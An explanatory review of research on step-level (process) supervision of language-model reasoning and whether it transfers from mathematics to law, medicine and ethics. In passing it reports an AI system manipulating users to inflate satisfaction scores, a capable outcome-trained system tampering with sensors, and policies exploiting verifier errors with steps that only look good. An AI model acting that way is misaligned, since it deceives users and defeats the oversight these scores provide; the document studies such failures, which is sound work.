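# Does step-level supervision transfer from checkable problems to open-ended judgment?

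## What is step-level supervision, and what would it mean for it to transfer?

Step-level supervision, or process supervision, trains AI systems on feedback about each step of their reasoning, whereas outcome supervision gives feedback only on the final answer. Researchers at DeepMind and OpenAI compared the two for language models in 2022 and 2023, using school and competition mathematics, and most later work has stayed close to mathematics. *PRO-Step* (2026), which applies step-level training to questions answered from retrieved documents, still describes the research as concentrated on formal reasoning, "where step correctness is logically verifiable".

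Lawyers, doctors and ethicists also reason in steps, but they often have no way to settle whether a step, or even a conclusion, is right. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), which announced the best-known experiment, claimed a benefit "at least in the math domain" and said it was unknown how broadly the results would apply beyond math.

### Steps, scores and votes

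A language model usually does better on a hard question when it first writes out its working, called its chain of thought. A step is whatever unit of that working the researchers decide to grade. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) and *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) both treat one line of text as a step. The model that writes the solution is called the policy, and a separate model that scores it is called a verifier.

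A process reward model (PRM) takes a chain of thought $S = (s_1, \ldots, s_k)$ and gives each step a score between 0 and 1. *VersaPRM* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) writes this as $\text{PRM}(S) \in [0,1]^k$, where the $i$-th score estimates whether step $i$ is correct and follows from what came before. An outcome reward model (ORM) learns from final-answer labels and gives the whole solution one score. Discriminative verifiers output their scores directly, while generative ones write a critique before the verdict. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) covers both types in detail.

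Training a PRM is ordinary classification. Each step carries a label $y_i$, 1 for good and 0 for bad, and the model adjusts its scores $r_i$ to reduce the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{i=1}^{k} \left[\, y_i \log r_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-r_i) \,\right],$$

which grows quickly when the model is confident and wrong. An ORM's loss has the same form with a single term for the whole solution.

To compare solutions, we have to combine each solution's $k$ scores into one. Taking the lowest score rates a solution by its weakest step. Multiplying the scores gives the estimated probability that every step is right, but it is slightly biased against long solutions (ten steps at 0.95 each multiply to 0.60). Lightman and colleagues tried both methods and found that the choice mattered little.

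Suppose a policy writes five solutions to one problem. Three end in answer B, with lowest step scores of 0.20, 0.30 and 0.25, and two end in C, with lowest step scores of 0.90 and 0.70. Majority voting ignores the scores and picks B, three votes to two. Weighted majority voting adds up the scores for each answer and picks C, 1.60 to 0.75. Best-of-N takes the highest-scoring solution, at 0.90, so it also picks C.

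Overruling the majority like this helps only if the scores track correctness in the subject at hand. If all five solutions had the same score, weighted voting would give the same answer as majority voting, and best-of-N would pick a solution at random. The gain over majority voting is therefore a natural measure of how useful a verifier is. When the scores carry no information, weighted voting should show a gain near zero.

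Both kinds of voting also need final answers that a program can match against each other. Uesato and colleagues pointed this out while working on problems where every answer is a whole number. Two legal opinions that recommend settling, but on different terms and for different reasons, can't be counted as votes for the same answer. Best-of-N can still choose between them because it needs only the verifier's scores, but the choice then depends entirely on the verifier.

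### Where the labels come from

Most of the difficulty is in the labels $y_i$, which researchers have obtained from people, sampled continuations, formal checkers and other language models.

The standard dataset of human step labels is PRM800K, which OpenAI released with the Lightman paper. It contains about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 mathematics problems. Labellers marked each line positive, negative or neutral and stopped at the first negative one. To qualify, they had to agree with the researchers' labels at least 75% of the time on a screening set of 30 questions. That is a modest threshold for high-school mathematics, which suggests that people can disagree about step labels even there. Suitable labellers were hard to find. In *Improving Mathematical Reasoning with Process Supervision*, a talk to OpenAI's user forum, Lightman (2023) recalled recruiting mathematics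 and physics PhD students who wanted something like a teaching assistant's job at slightly better pay.

*Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) labelled steps without human annotators. For each step, it had a language model continue the solution from that point eight times and counted how many continuations reached the known answer. If three of the eight do, "soft estimation" gives the step a label of 3/8. "Hard estimation", which was used for training, gives it a 1 because at least one continuation succeeded. This produced labels for roughly 440,000 solutions. Unlike a human label, this one records whether the model can still reach the right answer from that step, so a false statement can get a label of 1 if the model later ignores or corrects it.

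Formal checkers are programs that accept a proof only if each step follows by fixed rules. *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification* (2025) used two of them, Z3 and Isabelle, to label steps in logic and theorem-proving tasks. *LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to proofs in ordinary prose. A language model writes each sentence of a proof with a matching line for the Lean proof checker, without seeing Lean's output. Lean then runs the formal lines in order. Sentences before the first failure are labeled "correct", and the failing sentence and all later ones are labeled "incorrect". This produced 152,005 step labels on 10,634 proofs.

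Lean checks the formal line exactly, but the label on the sentence can be wrong if the two don't match. When the researchers had an AI judge audit the unfiltered data, it found no error in 20 of 47 proofs labelled "incorrect". The researchers then discarded proofs that failed only because of formalisation, but some noise remained. In each of the two largest classes of supposedly mathematical error, the judge still considered 13 of 30 flagged steps sound.

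A language model can also do the labelling, by reading a solution and marking the first bad step. This is inexpensive and can be done in any subject the model can read about, but the model may judge poorly without help. Zeng and colleagues gave their judge the correct answer and definitions of good and bad steps. When they withheld both, its agreement with their manual checks on solutions it had originally passed fell from 83% to 7%. *ScalePRM* (2025) uses more computation for judging instead of reference answers, but it too draws its training problems from mathematics.

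In principle, human labelling may not need an answer key, since a person can grade an argument on any topic. When a mathematician asked about proofs during the talk, Lightman said that checking each step does not require a final answer to compare against. PRM800K still used a key, however. The labellers could see the correct final answer, and the team used the key to find the solutions it mostly showed them, which looked convincing but ended in a wrong answer.

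### The founding experiments

Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind ran the first full comparison on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. They measured final-answer error, the share of problems with a wrong answer, and trace error, the share of correctly answered problems whose working contains at least one wrong step. In one example of trace error, a model correctly calculated that a character uses 12 face masks in two days, but its working included the statement "there are 2 days in a day".

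The two forms of supervision led to nearly the same final-answer error. With majority voting over 96 samples, it was 22.3% for a model that learned to imitate full written solutions and 23.5% for a model that learned from its own attempts, filtered only by whether the answer was right. The gap was larger for errors in the working, with a trace error of 11.4% for the first model and 19.8% for the second. The cheaper answer-only labels could be a reasonable choice for someone who cares only about the answer, but not for someone who will show the working to a student or a patient.

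The team trained two verifiers, a PRM on 9,856 human step labels from 1,560 solutions and an ORM on final answers only. Choosing among the imitator's solutions with the PRM brought final-answer error to 14.1% and trace error to 3.5%, compared with 14.8% and 4.4% with the ORM. The trace errors are too noisy to separate, since the plausible ranges run from about half a percent to 6.5% for the PRM and to 8.3% for the ORM. Surprisingly, the ORM's predictions matched human step labels 85% of the time and the final-answer labels it was trained on only 77% of the time, so it had learned to recognise good steps from final answers alone.

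The likely reason is that wrong steps in mathematics seldom lead to the right answer, so a correct answer is decent evidence of correct working. Uesato and colleagues warned that this should not hold everywhere. They gave the example of a system that gets a good outcome through bad conduct, by manipulating its users into reporting higher satisfaction. If they are right, equal performance from outcome and step labels in arithmetic is a poor guide to how the two would compare in less clear-cut subjects.

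Lightman and colleagues used a stronger policy, built on GPT-4, and harder problems, from a set of high-school competition questions called MATH. The policy generated 1,860 solutions to each of 500 held-out problems. Best-of-N selection with the PRM found a correct answer on 78.2% of them, compared with 72.4% with the ORM and 69.6% for majority voting. The PRM's lead grew with the number of candidate solutions.

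That comparison didn't isolate the effect of the labels, because the two verifiers were trained on different solutions. The ORM's came from a much larger uniform sample, while the PRM's included many convincing but wrong solutions. So the team ran a second experiment in which smaller verifiers were all trained on the same solutions and only the labels differed, with the big PRM standing in for human labellers. Step labels gave better results at every amount of data. Outcome labels worked noticeably better when they came from the big PRM instead of an answer check, because the PRM rejected solutions that reached the right answer by bad reasoning. Some of the advantage of step-level supervision therefore came from rejecting those solutions, and the rest from marking where a solution went wrong. This is the best early evidence that step-level supervision itself helps, and it comes entirely from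 mathematics.

The same paper contains the first test that looks like transfer. The test used questions from Advanced Placement (AP) exams, which American high-school students sit for college credit, and from the AMC mathematics competitions, all published after the researchers had assembled the policy's training data. The policy wrote 100 solutions per question.

| Exam | Questions | PRM | ORM | Majority voting |
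|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 45 | 86.7% | 68.9% | 80.0% |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 80.0% | 68.9% | 71.7% |
| AP Physics | 45 | 86.7% | 77.8% | 82.2% |
| AMC 10/12 | 84 | 53.2% | 49.1% | 32.8% |
| All | 234 | 72.9% | 63.8% | 61.3% |

The PRM came first on every exam, and the ORM did worse than majority voting on the three AP exams. But 129 of the 234 questions are mathematics. On the 105 chemistry and physics questions, the PRM got only about seven more right than majority voting. Both subjects also involve a lot of calculation, and Zeng and colleagues class them as adjacent to mathematics. None of the exams tested judgments like assessing a negligence claim or making a diagnosis. Lightman and colleagues claimed only that the PRM tolerates "a modest amount of distribution shift", which seems about right.

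### A scale of checkability

Lightman said in the same talk that the work focused on mathematics because it comes with an answer key, whereas reasoning in philosophy or creative writing is much harder to evaluate. Other cases fall in between, and it helps to ask separately how one could check the conclusion of an argument and how one could check a single step.

| Task | What can settle the conclusion | What can settle a step |
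|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | A proof checker | A proof checker |
| Problem with a numerical answer | An answer key | A competent reader, usually without dispute |
| Multiple-choice exam in law or medicine | An answer key | An expert, with some room for dispute |
| Free-text case analysis | Experts, often working from a rubric (a written list of grading criteria) | Experts; records and cited sources settle points of fact |
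| Contested moral question | Nothing that all sides accept | Logic and evidence for some steps, nothing agreed for the weighing of values |

A problem can have checkable steps without a checkable final answer, or a checkable answer without checkable steps. A prose proof in mathematics has no final answer to look up, as Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues note, but every step in it is right or wrong. A multiple-choice question about contract law has an answer key, but two good lawyers might disagree about a sentence in the explanation.

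*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar gradient in training rewards. At one end, programs compare answers or run code. Further along, learned reward models, rubrics and language-model judges give scores that stand in for what people want. The less a reward depends on independent evidence, the more easily a policy can exploit the reward's mistakes. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) lists the difficulty of defining process rewards among the drawbacks of PRMs.

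Clinical notes are an example from the lower half of the table. *Process-Supervised Reward Models for Verifying Clinical Note Generation* (2024) trains a PRM to score each line of a note. In one example, the PRM gave a score of 0.0067 to a line starting the patient on ibuprofen, which the researchers marked as a hallucinated treatment. Whether a note matches the consultation is a question of fact, and a PRM could be excellent at answering it but useless at the medical judgment of whether ibuprofen would have been a sensible choice.

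Most of the results under "law" and "medicine" in this literature come from the middle row. Zeng and colleagues tested on MMLU-Pro, a set of college-level multiple-choice questions in 14 subjects. Its law questions differ from its mathematics questions in vocabulary, background knowledge and the kind of inference they require, but they still have an answer key. A good result on them is evidence that a method still works when the subject changes, but only weak evidence about what happens when nobody can say which answer is correct.

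Multiple-choice questions add another problem, because a guess can be right. Suppose a step is so bad that every continuation after it is a blind guess among four options. With eight continuations, the hard-estimation rule from *Math-Shepherd* would still label the step as good about 90% of the time, because the chance that at least one guess is right is $1 - (3/4)^8$. With ten options, the figure is still 57%. Soft estimation works better, giving the step an average score of about 0.25 with four options or 0.10 with ten. Problems with numerical answers mostly avoid this, because a blind guess is unlikely to match a number like 3,417.

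### Three senses of transfer

Researchers who ask whether step-level supervision "generalises" may be asking about the trained verifier, the trained policy or the training recipe, and each question needs its own experiment.

Verifier transfer means that a PRM trained on mathematics gives useful scores to reasoning in another subject without further training. The usual evidence is a gain over majority voting on the new subject's questions. A more direct test is first-error detection, in which the verifier must find the earliest wrong step in a solution. ProcessBench, the standard benchmark for this, has 3,400 mathematics cases annotated by human experts, so a high score on it cannot show transfer to law. Either test should also be run on the same base model without the step-level training, as a control. A capable language model can already find flaws in a legal argument, and without the control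 that ability could be wrongly credited to PRM800K.

Reasoner transfer concerns the policy. Researchers train a model on mathematics using step scores as rewards, then have it answer questions from another field on its own. Lightman and colleagues kept their policy fixed. Wang and colleagues trained theirs with step-level rewards, but tested it only within mathematics. These rewards raised the accuracy of Mistral-7B, a small open model, from 77.9% to 84.1% on GSM8K, while rewards from an ORM raised it to 81.8%, so the advantage of step-level supervision was 2.3 points. A convincing test of reasoner transfer would again train one model with each kind of reward on mathematics, but compare them on questions from another field. Without the outcome-trained model, an improvement in law would show that training on mathematics helps with legal questions, but not that step-level rewards help more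 than outcome rewards.

Method transfer is the most modest of these claims: the training method works in a new subject once someone has collected new step labels there. *BioPRM* (2026) attempts this by training a verifier on step judgments about biology laboratory protocols. The PRM for clinical notes is another attempt. Good evidence for method transfer would be a PRM that beats an ORM trained on the same solutions from the same subject. The test grades should also come from a different source than the step labels. If one language model provides both, a high score may mean only that the PRM has learned to imitate that model's judgments.

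Step-level supervision can transfer in one sense without transferring in another. Zeng and colleagues found that PRMs trained on mathematics gained little over majority voting in law, while a PRM that they retrained on labels from many subjects gained considerably more. This shows weak verifier transfer and better method transfer, but all the questions had an answer key. For a contested moral question, even the test is hard to specify because there is no accuracy to compute. Researchers have to measure agreement with human judges instead, and must then decide what to do when the judges disagree.

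## What are the arguments that it should or should not transfer?

Some reasoning errors can occur in any subject. A legal opinion, like an algebra solution, can contradict itself, draw a conclusion that doesn't follow or rely on an unsupported assumption. A PRM trained on mathematics should recognise these errors in a contract dispute too, provided it has learned to detect the errors themselves and not just how they look in mathematical text. This would be useful only if such errors are common in what models write about law or medicine.

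PRMs may not learn anything so general. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, point out that even a small rewording gives a reward model an input it has probably never seen, which helps explain why scores can shift after superficial edits. Moving from algebra to case law is a much bigger change. Subjects also differ in what counts as an unsupported step. A mathematician can't assume without a reason that a function is continuous, but a doctor who suspects bacterial meningitis rightly starts antibiotics before the tests confirm it. If the faults are universal, a mathematics PRM should catch a planted contradiction in a legal opinion about as often as in a proof.

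Judging a step is also often easier than producing it. A doctor who would never have thought of a rare diagnosis can often confirm it once a colleague suggests it. *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2025) describes classes of problems where checking a solution is computationally feasible but generating one may not be. On the other side, the survey *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) reports that self-correction gets worse when the critic shares the generator's blind spots, and that a model can't find a fact it never learned by critiquing itself. This suggests that verifiers will help most with careless mistakes and least with missing knowledge, unless they can look things up. But these arguments apply whether or not a verifier is trained at the step level.

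What the training might add is a set of checking habits, such as reading every line and not being swayed by fluent prose or a plausible answer. Mathematics is a good place to learn them because most of its labels are right. Learning theory supports part of this. Balcan and colleagues study a learner that sees solutions with the first wrong step marked. If one of $|V|$ candidate verifiers is perfect, then

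$$m = \frac{1}{\epsilon}\left(\ln |V| + \ln \frac{1}{\delta}\right)$$

examples are enough to find a verifier with an error rate of at most $\epsilon$, with probability $1-\delta$. For a million candidates and 5% for both $\epsilon$ and $\delta$, that is only 337 examples. But the guarantee covers new solutions drawn from the same distribution as the training set. A stronger type of verifier in the same paper tolerates unfamiliar reasoning, though still not unfamiliar kinds of problem. The jump from mathematics to law is therefore an empirical bet. If it pays off, a PRM should beat its own base model in law, and by more when its mathematical labels were cleaner.

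Step labels are attractive for training the policy because they show where a solution failed. Pan and colleagues point out that an outcome reward is zero at every point until the end, so it doesn't show a model with a wrong ten-step answer which step to change. This problem isn't specific to mathematics, so it supports method transfer. Step labels collected in law should train a better legal reasoner than outcome labels on the same cases, especially on long chains. The best reply is that the feedback usually comes from a PRM, which *VeriGate* (2026) stresses is a learned model that can be biased, badly calibrated or open to exploitation. Balcan and colleagues describe how a policy could exploit a verifier even without any intent to cheat. If the policy keeps replacing a rejected step until the verifier accepts one, it may end up with a step that the verifier wrongly accepts.

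### Supervising process when outcomes are unavailable

*Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, a 2022 post by Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun of the research nonprofit Ought, made a broader case for method transfer. Ought was interested in tasks like long-range forecasting, policy decisions and theoretical research, where outcomes arrive too late to train on, or never. People already trust some work of this kind because of how it was done. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because its deployment followed a well-understood plan, not because they had watched many similar telescopes unfold.

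The post's example is a literature review on whether to take iron supplements. The reviewer clarifies the question, searches for studies, discards those that are off-topic or badly designed, and summarises the rest. A person can demonstrate and grade each of these tasks without knowing the answer to the original question.

Another argument is that training a system on an outcome measure is unsafe because it gives the system an incentive to raise the measure by any available means. For a very capable system, these could include tampering with sensors or corrupting institutions. Ought instead proposes building systems from parts whose roles people understand, and judging each part by how well it does its job. An AI business adviser built this way would learn to propose actions that look good to a well-informed supervisor beforehand, instead of whatever turned out to raise profits.

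Stuhlmüller and Byun conceded that training a whole system on its final results can almost always do better on any single metric, and that this approach had already replaced more structured systems in computer vision and language processing. One reader of Ought's post suggested that limited human supervision might be better used to specify the outcome. Ought's plan also depends on breaking a long task into short ones that make sense on their own, which may be impossible for some judgments.

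Step-level training of one large network is a looser version of what Ought proposed, because the network doesn't have separate parts with known roles. The network can also learn to write steps that only look good to the scorer, so the safety benefit is only as reliable as the scorer's judgment. Where that judgment is reliable, step-trained models should reach good results by bad means less often, even if their final results are no better. The trace errors in DeepMind's grade-school experiment followed a similar pattern.

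### A legal chain with five steps

The following example illustrates the arguments against transfer. A lender in England made an ordinary written loan of £20,000, due for repayment on 1 March 2018. The borrower missed the date but paid £500 towards the debt in May 2020. In June 2025 the lender asks whether it is too late to sue, and a model writes the five steps below. The last column concerns a verifier that can detect contradictions and bad inferences but has no legal knowledge.

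| Step | Fault | Could logic alone catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The borrower missed the repayment date, so the right to sue arose on 1 March 2018. | None | – |
| 2. A lender has three years to sue on an ordinary contract. | False premise: the limit is six years | No, this needs legal knowledge |
| 3. Three years from 1 March 2018 is 1 March 2022. | Wrong sum: it is 2021 | Yes |
| 4. It is now June 2025, so the lender is too late. | Missing step: the part payment restarted the clock | No, this needs legal knowledge and a sense of what is missing |
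| 5. The lender should therefore write off the debt. | No weighing of alternatives, such as negotiating | Partly: the "therefore" is too quick, but whether the advice is good is a matter of judgment |

Correcting the sum in step 3 doesn't change the conclusion. Correcting the time limit as well moves the deadline to 1 March 2024, but the lender still appears to be too late. The model's most serious error was leaving out the effect of the £500 payment, which changes the answer because it started a new six-year period that runs to May 2026.

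The simplest argument against transfer is that many errors in law and medicine are false premises, as in step 2. Practice at checking algebra doesn't teach the English limitation period. The best reply is that a large language model may already encode the period, and step-level training may teach it to use that information when checking. Otherwise it can consult a source. *PRO-Step* trains its verifier to judge both whether each step is logically valid and whether the retrieved documents support it, since PRMs built for mathematics lack the second check. If false premises are the main obstacle, a mathematics PRM should help less in law than in physics, most of the errors it misses should be factual, and access to documents should close much of the gap between the two fields.

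Step 4 is an example of defeasible reasoning, in which a conclusion is reasonable on the available information but a new fact can overturn it. Deduction doesn't behave like this. If a conclusion $\varphi$ follows from a set of premises $\Gamma$, it still follows after the addition of any further premise $\psi$:

$$\Gamma \vdash \varphi \quad \Longrightarrow \quad \Gamma \cup \{\psi\} \vdash \varphi.$$

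"The deadline has passed, so the lender is too late" is a good inference until someone mentions the payment. Likewise, a doctor may reasonably diagnose a viral infection in the morning and withdraw the diagnosis that afternoon when a blood culture grows bacteria.

If all the facts are in the question, a verifier can take them into account at every step. The verifiers that Balcan and colleagues study judge each step from the problem and the steps before it. But if new evidence, such as a bank statement showing a payment, turns up at step 8, the verifier's earlier approval of step 4 no longer means that step 4's conclusion stands. The verifier would have to check it again. Training on mathematics does little to teach a PRM to recheck steps, so it will probably keep giving high scores to conclusions that later evidence has overturned. Scoring a solution by its weakest step can cause the opposite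 problem, because it penalises a solution for a wrong provisional diagnosis that is later corrected. *PRO-Step* makes some allowance for such corrections. Its policy can follow a bad search with a better one, so the researchers labelled the steps after an error instead of discarding them.

Defeasibility also makes missing steps harder to notice. In a proof, leaving out a necessary premise is visible because the next line doesn't follow. In the loan example, step 4 follows from the general rule about deadlines, and only someone who knows the exceptions would think to look for a payment. A knowledgeable verifier could still mark step 4 down as premature, or follow a rubric that lists the necessary checks. But it would then be doing a good part of the lawyer's work, so judging the reasoning would no longer be much easier than producing it. Verifiers should therefore find omissions much less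 often than false statements.

Step 5 requires weighing considerations, and the importance of one often depends on the others. Legal costs of £3,000 matter a great deal if the borrower is bankrupt, but very little if the borrower is rich and likely to pay as soon as the lender sues. A grader could mark the sentences about costs and assets as accurate and still not know whether the advice was good. Grading the weighing step in light of the earlier steps seems the right solution, but that step then contains most of the judgment, so its label is close to an outcome label. On tasks that consist mainly of weighing, step-level scoring should have little advantage over scoring the whole answer.

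Finally, experts may disagree about what a good step is. If two lawyers agree on each step 90% of the time, independently of the other steps, they would agree on all five steps of a chain only 59% of the time ($0.9^5$). People disagree about some steps in mathematics too, so the difference is partly one of degree, and most of the disagreement may fall on the few steps that weigh values. If so, verifiers should match experts well on facts and inferences but poorly on those steps, where even moral experts may not agree with each other.

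### When step labels are worth more than outcome labels

Theorists have studied how much extra information step labels provide. In the usual set-up, a chain has $H$ steps, each with a true reward. Step supervision reveals every reward, while outcome supervision reveals only one number that combines them. Theorists ask how many labelled chains a learner needs to find a nearly optimal policy.

If the outcome is the sum of the step rewards, step labels help surprisingly little. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove that learning from outcomes is no harder than learning from steps, apart from factors polynomial in the number of steps $H$, provided the data cover the relevant situations well. Their method estimates the hidden step rewards by finding the ones whose sums best fit the observed totals. Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision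 Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, show that with good coverage, getting within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy takes on the order of $H^4/\varepsilon^2$ chains with outcome labels, against $H^3/\varepsilon^2$ with step labels. For 20 steps, outcome labels require roughly 20 times as many chains.

However, Ren and Xie show that if a single bad step ruins the result, as in a proof, the number of chains needed with outcome labels can grow like $2^H$, where $H$ is the number of steps. This is because outcome labels give no sign of progress until every step is right. Their bound implies that, in the worst case, bringing the expected shortfall in success probability below one-eighth takes more than 8 labelled chains for five steps and more than 262,144 for twenty. These figures don't predict how many chains a particular language model would need.

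Even on short chains, outcome feedback can require far more attempts than step-level feedback. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) constructs a two-step problem whose rewards depend on $d$ features. The number of attempts needed grows exponentially with $d$ under outcome feedback, but only roughly as $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ with feedback on each step.

Emadi (2026), in *The Critical Horizon*, studies how quickly evidence about an early step fades. Suppose each later step preserves at most a fraction $\eta$ of the statistical difference between a good and a bad version of that step. With $n$ outcome labels and an initial difference of $\Delta^2$, one can trace a failure back about

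$$H_{\text{crit}} \approx \frac{\ln(n\Delta^2)}{\ln(1/\eta)}$$

steps. A million labels and $\Delta^2 = 0.1$ give a reach of about 109 steps if $\eta = 0.9$, but only 32 if $\eta = 0.7$. Sampling more attempts from the same starting point helps only up to a limit. If their outcomes have a correlation of 0.1, no number of attempts is worth more than ten independent ones.

These results can all be true because they assume different things about how rewards combine and what the data cover. Coverage is a particular problem for language models. Jia and colleagues' result requires data that include each relevant situation often enough, but a language model's situation includes everything it has written so far, so two chains that differ in an early word never reach the same situation again. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that covering situations then means covering whole chains, which can be exponentially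 harder. Emadi places long reasoning chains outside their favourable case for a similar reason.

On this analysis, step labels may help less in law than in mathematics, even if the labels are perfect. A defendant with three independent defences needs only one to succeed, so a false step in one defence can defeat that defence without losing the case. In theory, step labels should help most with long arguments whose conclusion depends on every step, and less with opinions that rest on several separate grounds.

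### Does every step have a true label?

All of these theorems assume that the true step rewards are given. Jia and colleagues include a "ground truth reward model" in their definitions, Emadi treats step validity as a label supplied from outside, and the result on 337 examples assumes there is a perfect verifier to imitate. In the loan example, this assumption is reasonable for steps 2 and 3, because the time limit is six years and the sum is wrong no matter who does the labelling.

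Random labelling mistakes do little damage to the assumption. Ren and Xie, for instance, require outcome labels to be right only on average. But two lawyers who disagree about step 5 because they value certainty and money differently aren't making random errors around a correct answer. One way to repair the theory is to define the true label as the share of a chosen panel that would accept the step. That share is a sound target for learning, and a label of 0.6 would mean that 60% of the panel would accept the step. But the theorems would then be about winning the panel's approval, and a different panel could produce a different best policy.

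Step-level supervision can also handle considerations that depend on one another, because a step's reward can depend on everything written before it. The same sentence about legal costs can then score well in one opinion and badly in another. But this brings back the coverage problem, since almost every step then occurs in a situation that appears only once in the data. Even with good step scores, someone has to decide how to combine them into a verdict on the whole. Ren and Xie assume a known rule, such as adding or multiplying the scores, and list this assumption among the limitations of their work. There is no agreed rule for combining the considerations in a decision about end-of-life care.

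Jia and colleagues offer a way to obtain step rewards from outcomes, without labelling steps. They prove that a step's advantage is a valid reward. The advantage is how much the step raises or lowers the expected result compared with what the policy would do on average from that point. Using the expected result after the step instead, as *Math-Shepherd* does when it counts successful continuations, can lead to a worse policy. Either quantity can be estimated by sampling continuations and checking their answers, which is possible for a multiple-choice law question but not for a contested moral question, because there is nothing to check the answers against.

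Missing steps are the hardest case, because there is no text to label. Balcan and colleagues note that their framework does not explicitly check whether a chain of reasoning completes the proof. Emadi observes that in some processes validity is a property of the whole sequence, which makes inspection at the end necessary. This undermines the theorems' assumption that the outcome is always some combination of the step rewards. Under that assumption, step labels contain at least as much information as an outcome label, apart from noise. But if an opinion's main fault is that it never mentions the £500 payment, a lawyer who grades the whole opinion can record that fault, while labels on its individual sentences may not.

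## Do verifiers trained on mathematics recognise good reasoning in other subjects?

Zeng and colleagues ran the most direct test, evaluating mathematics PRMs on all 14 subjects of MMLU-Pro. They drew 150 questions per subject and removed 41 duplicates, which left 145 in law and 149 in philosophy. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small general-purpose model, wrote 16 solutions per question, and each PRM rated each solution by its lowest-scoring step. The researchers then compared majority voting weighted by these ratings with plain majority voting.

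The table shows the accuracy of majority voting and how many points each verifier added. The first three PRMs were trained only on mathematics. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM and LlamaPRM800K were both trained on OpenAI's human step labels, but Qwen2.5-Math-PRM started from a language model specialised in mathematics and LlamaPRM800K from a general one. VersaPRM is the researchers' own multi-subject verifier.

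| Subject | Majority voting (%) | Math-Shepherd | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM | LlamaPRM800K | VersaPRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 62.40 | +1.73 | +4.80 | +3.00 | +6.47 |
| Physics | 58.53 | +3.34 | +2.94 | +2.94 | +6.34 |
| Chemistry | 58.67 | +1.46 | +2.00 | +1.80 | +7.46 |
| Business | 61.34 | +0.87 | +1.68 | +1.28 | +3.16 |
| Engineering | 51.67 | −0.60 | +1.46 | +0.60 | +3.60 |
| Psychology | 61.60 | −0.13 | +0.67 | +0.27 | +2.93 |
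| Other | 55.53 | −0.06 | +0.54 | +1.54 | +3.47 |
| Economics | 62.00 | +0.33 | +0.53 | +0.40 | +2.27 |
| Law | 35.93 | +1.31 | +0.35 | +0.97 | +7.93 |
| Philosophy | 44.83 | −0.13 | +0.34 | +0.47 | +4.30 |
| Computer science | 55.80 | +0.27 | +0.33 | +0.60 | +2.80 |
| Biology | 75.38 | +0.00 | +0.31 | +1.00 | +4.62 |
| History | 49.20 | +0.67 | +0.20 | +0.67 | +1.47 |
| Health | 63.36 | +0.57 | +0.14 | +1.14 | +2.14 |

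Qwen2.5-Math-PRM added 4.80 points in mathematics, or about seven questions out of 150, and 0.35 points in law, or half a question out of 145. (Half-questions are possible because the accuracies appear to be averages over repeated draws of 16 solutions.) The law gain is too small to mean much. If weighting the votes changed the result on ten law questions, chance alone would typically produce a net gain or loss of about three, or two points. Pooling the nine subjects that the researchers class as not adjacent to mathematics is safer. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM added 0.40 points across them, or about five questions out of 1,309.

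In their abstract, Zeng and colleagues contrast a 7.9% gain in law for VersaPRM with 1.3% for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM. The first figure matches the table if it means percentage points. The second seems to be a mix-up, because Math-Shepherd gained 1.31 points and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM only 0.35. The conclusion is the same either way, since even 1.31 points is only about two questions.

The mathematics PRMs did worse still at best-of-N, the only one of these methods that also works for open-ended answers. The publicly available PRMs did not beat majority voting even in neighbouring subjects like physics and chemistry.

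### Retraining on many subjects

Zeng and colleagues then collected step labels in all 14 subjects. They took 5,750 MMLU-Pro questions that weren't in the test and had the same small model write 16 solutions to each. After they discarded solutions that were too long or had no readable answer, 84,098 remained. They used a larger model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, to find the first bad step in each solution, giving it the correct answer for reference. It found a bad step in 47,163 solutions and none in the other 36,935.

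The researchers checked 90 of these verdicts by hand. They agreed with 83% of the 30 passes and 70% of the 60 faults, and estimated that about three-quarters of all solutions were labelled correctly. They cite a figure of about 80% for PRM800K, which humans labelled, so the language model's labels were not obviously much worse than human ones.

VersaPRM is LlamaPRM800K trained further on these labels. Across the nine subjects furthest from mathematics, it beat majority voting by 3.31 points (roughly 43 questions), compared with 0.86 points (roughly 11 questions) for LlamaPRM800K. The pattern was similar when a 70B model wrote the solutions. VersaPRM also slightly improved the law answers of DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger reasoning model.

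VersaPRM might have learned only what MMLU-Pro questions look like. To check this, the team trained two smaller versions on equal amounts of the new data, one with only mathematics questions and one with a random mix of subjects. Both versions saw the same question format, but the mixed one did better outside mathematics and slightly better within it, so the format probably doesn't explain the whole gain. But the comparison doesn't show that labels from one subject help in another, because the mix included every subject on the test.

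The researchers also trained a version of VersaPRM directly from the general Llama model, skipping the 800,000 mathematical step labels in PRM800K. This version did worse in mathematics but about equally well in other subjects. So once a verifier has step labels from many subjects, the mathematical labels in PRM800K seem to add little outside mathematics.

### How much the labels depended on the answer key

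When the judge no longer had the correct answer or the definitions of good and bad steps, agreement fell from 83% to 7% on solutions it had originally passed, but only from 70% to 62% on those it had originally faulted.

Without its aids, the judge began to reject almost every solution. The researchers had considered about 25 of the 30 solutions in the first group sound. The judge agreed with them on only two of the 30, so it must have rejected at least 23 of those 25. The second figure barely moved because a judge that rejects everything still does fairly well on solutions that contain an error.

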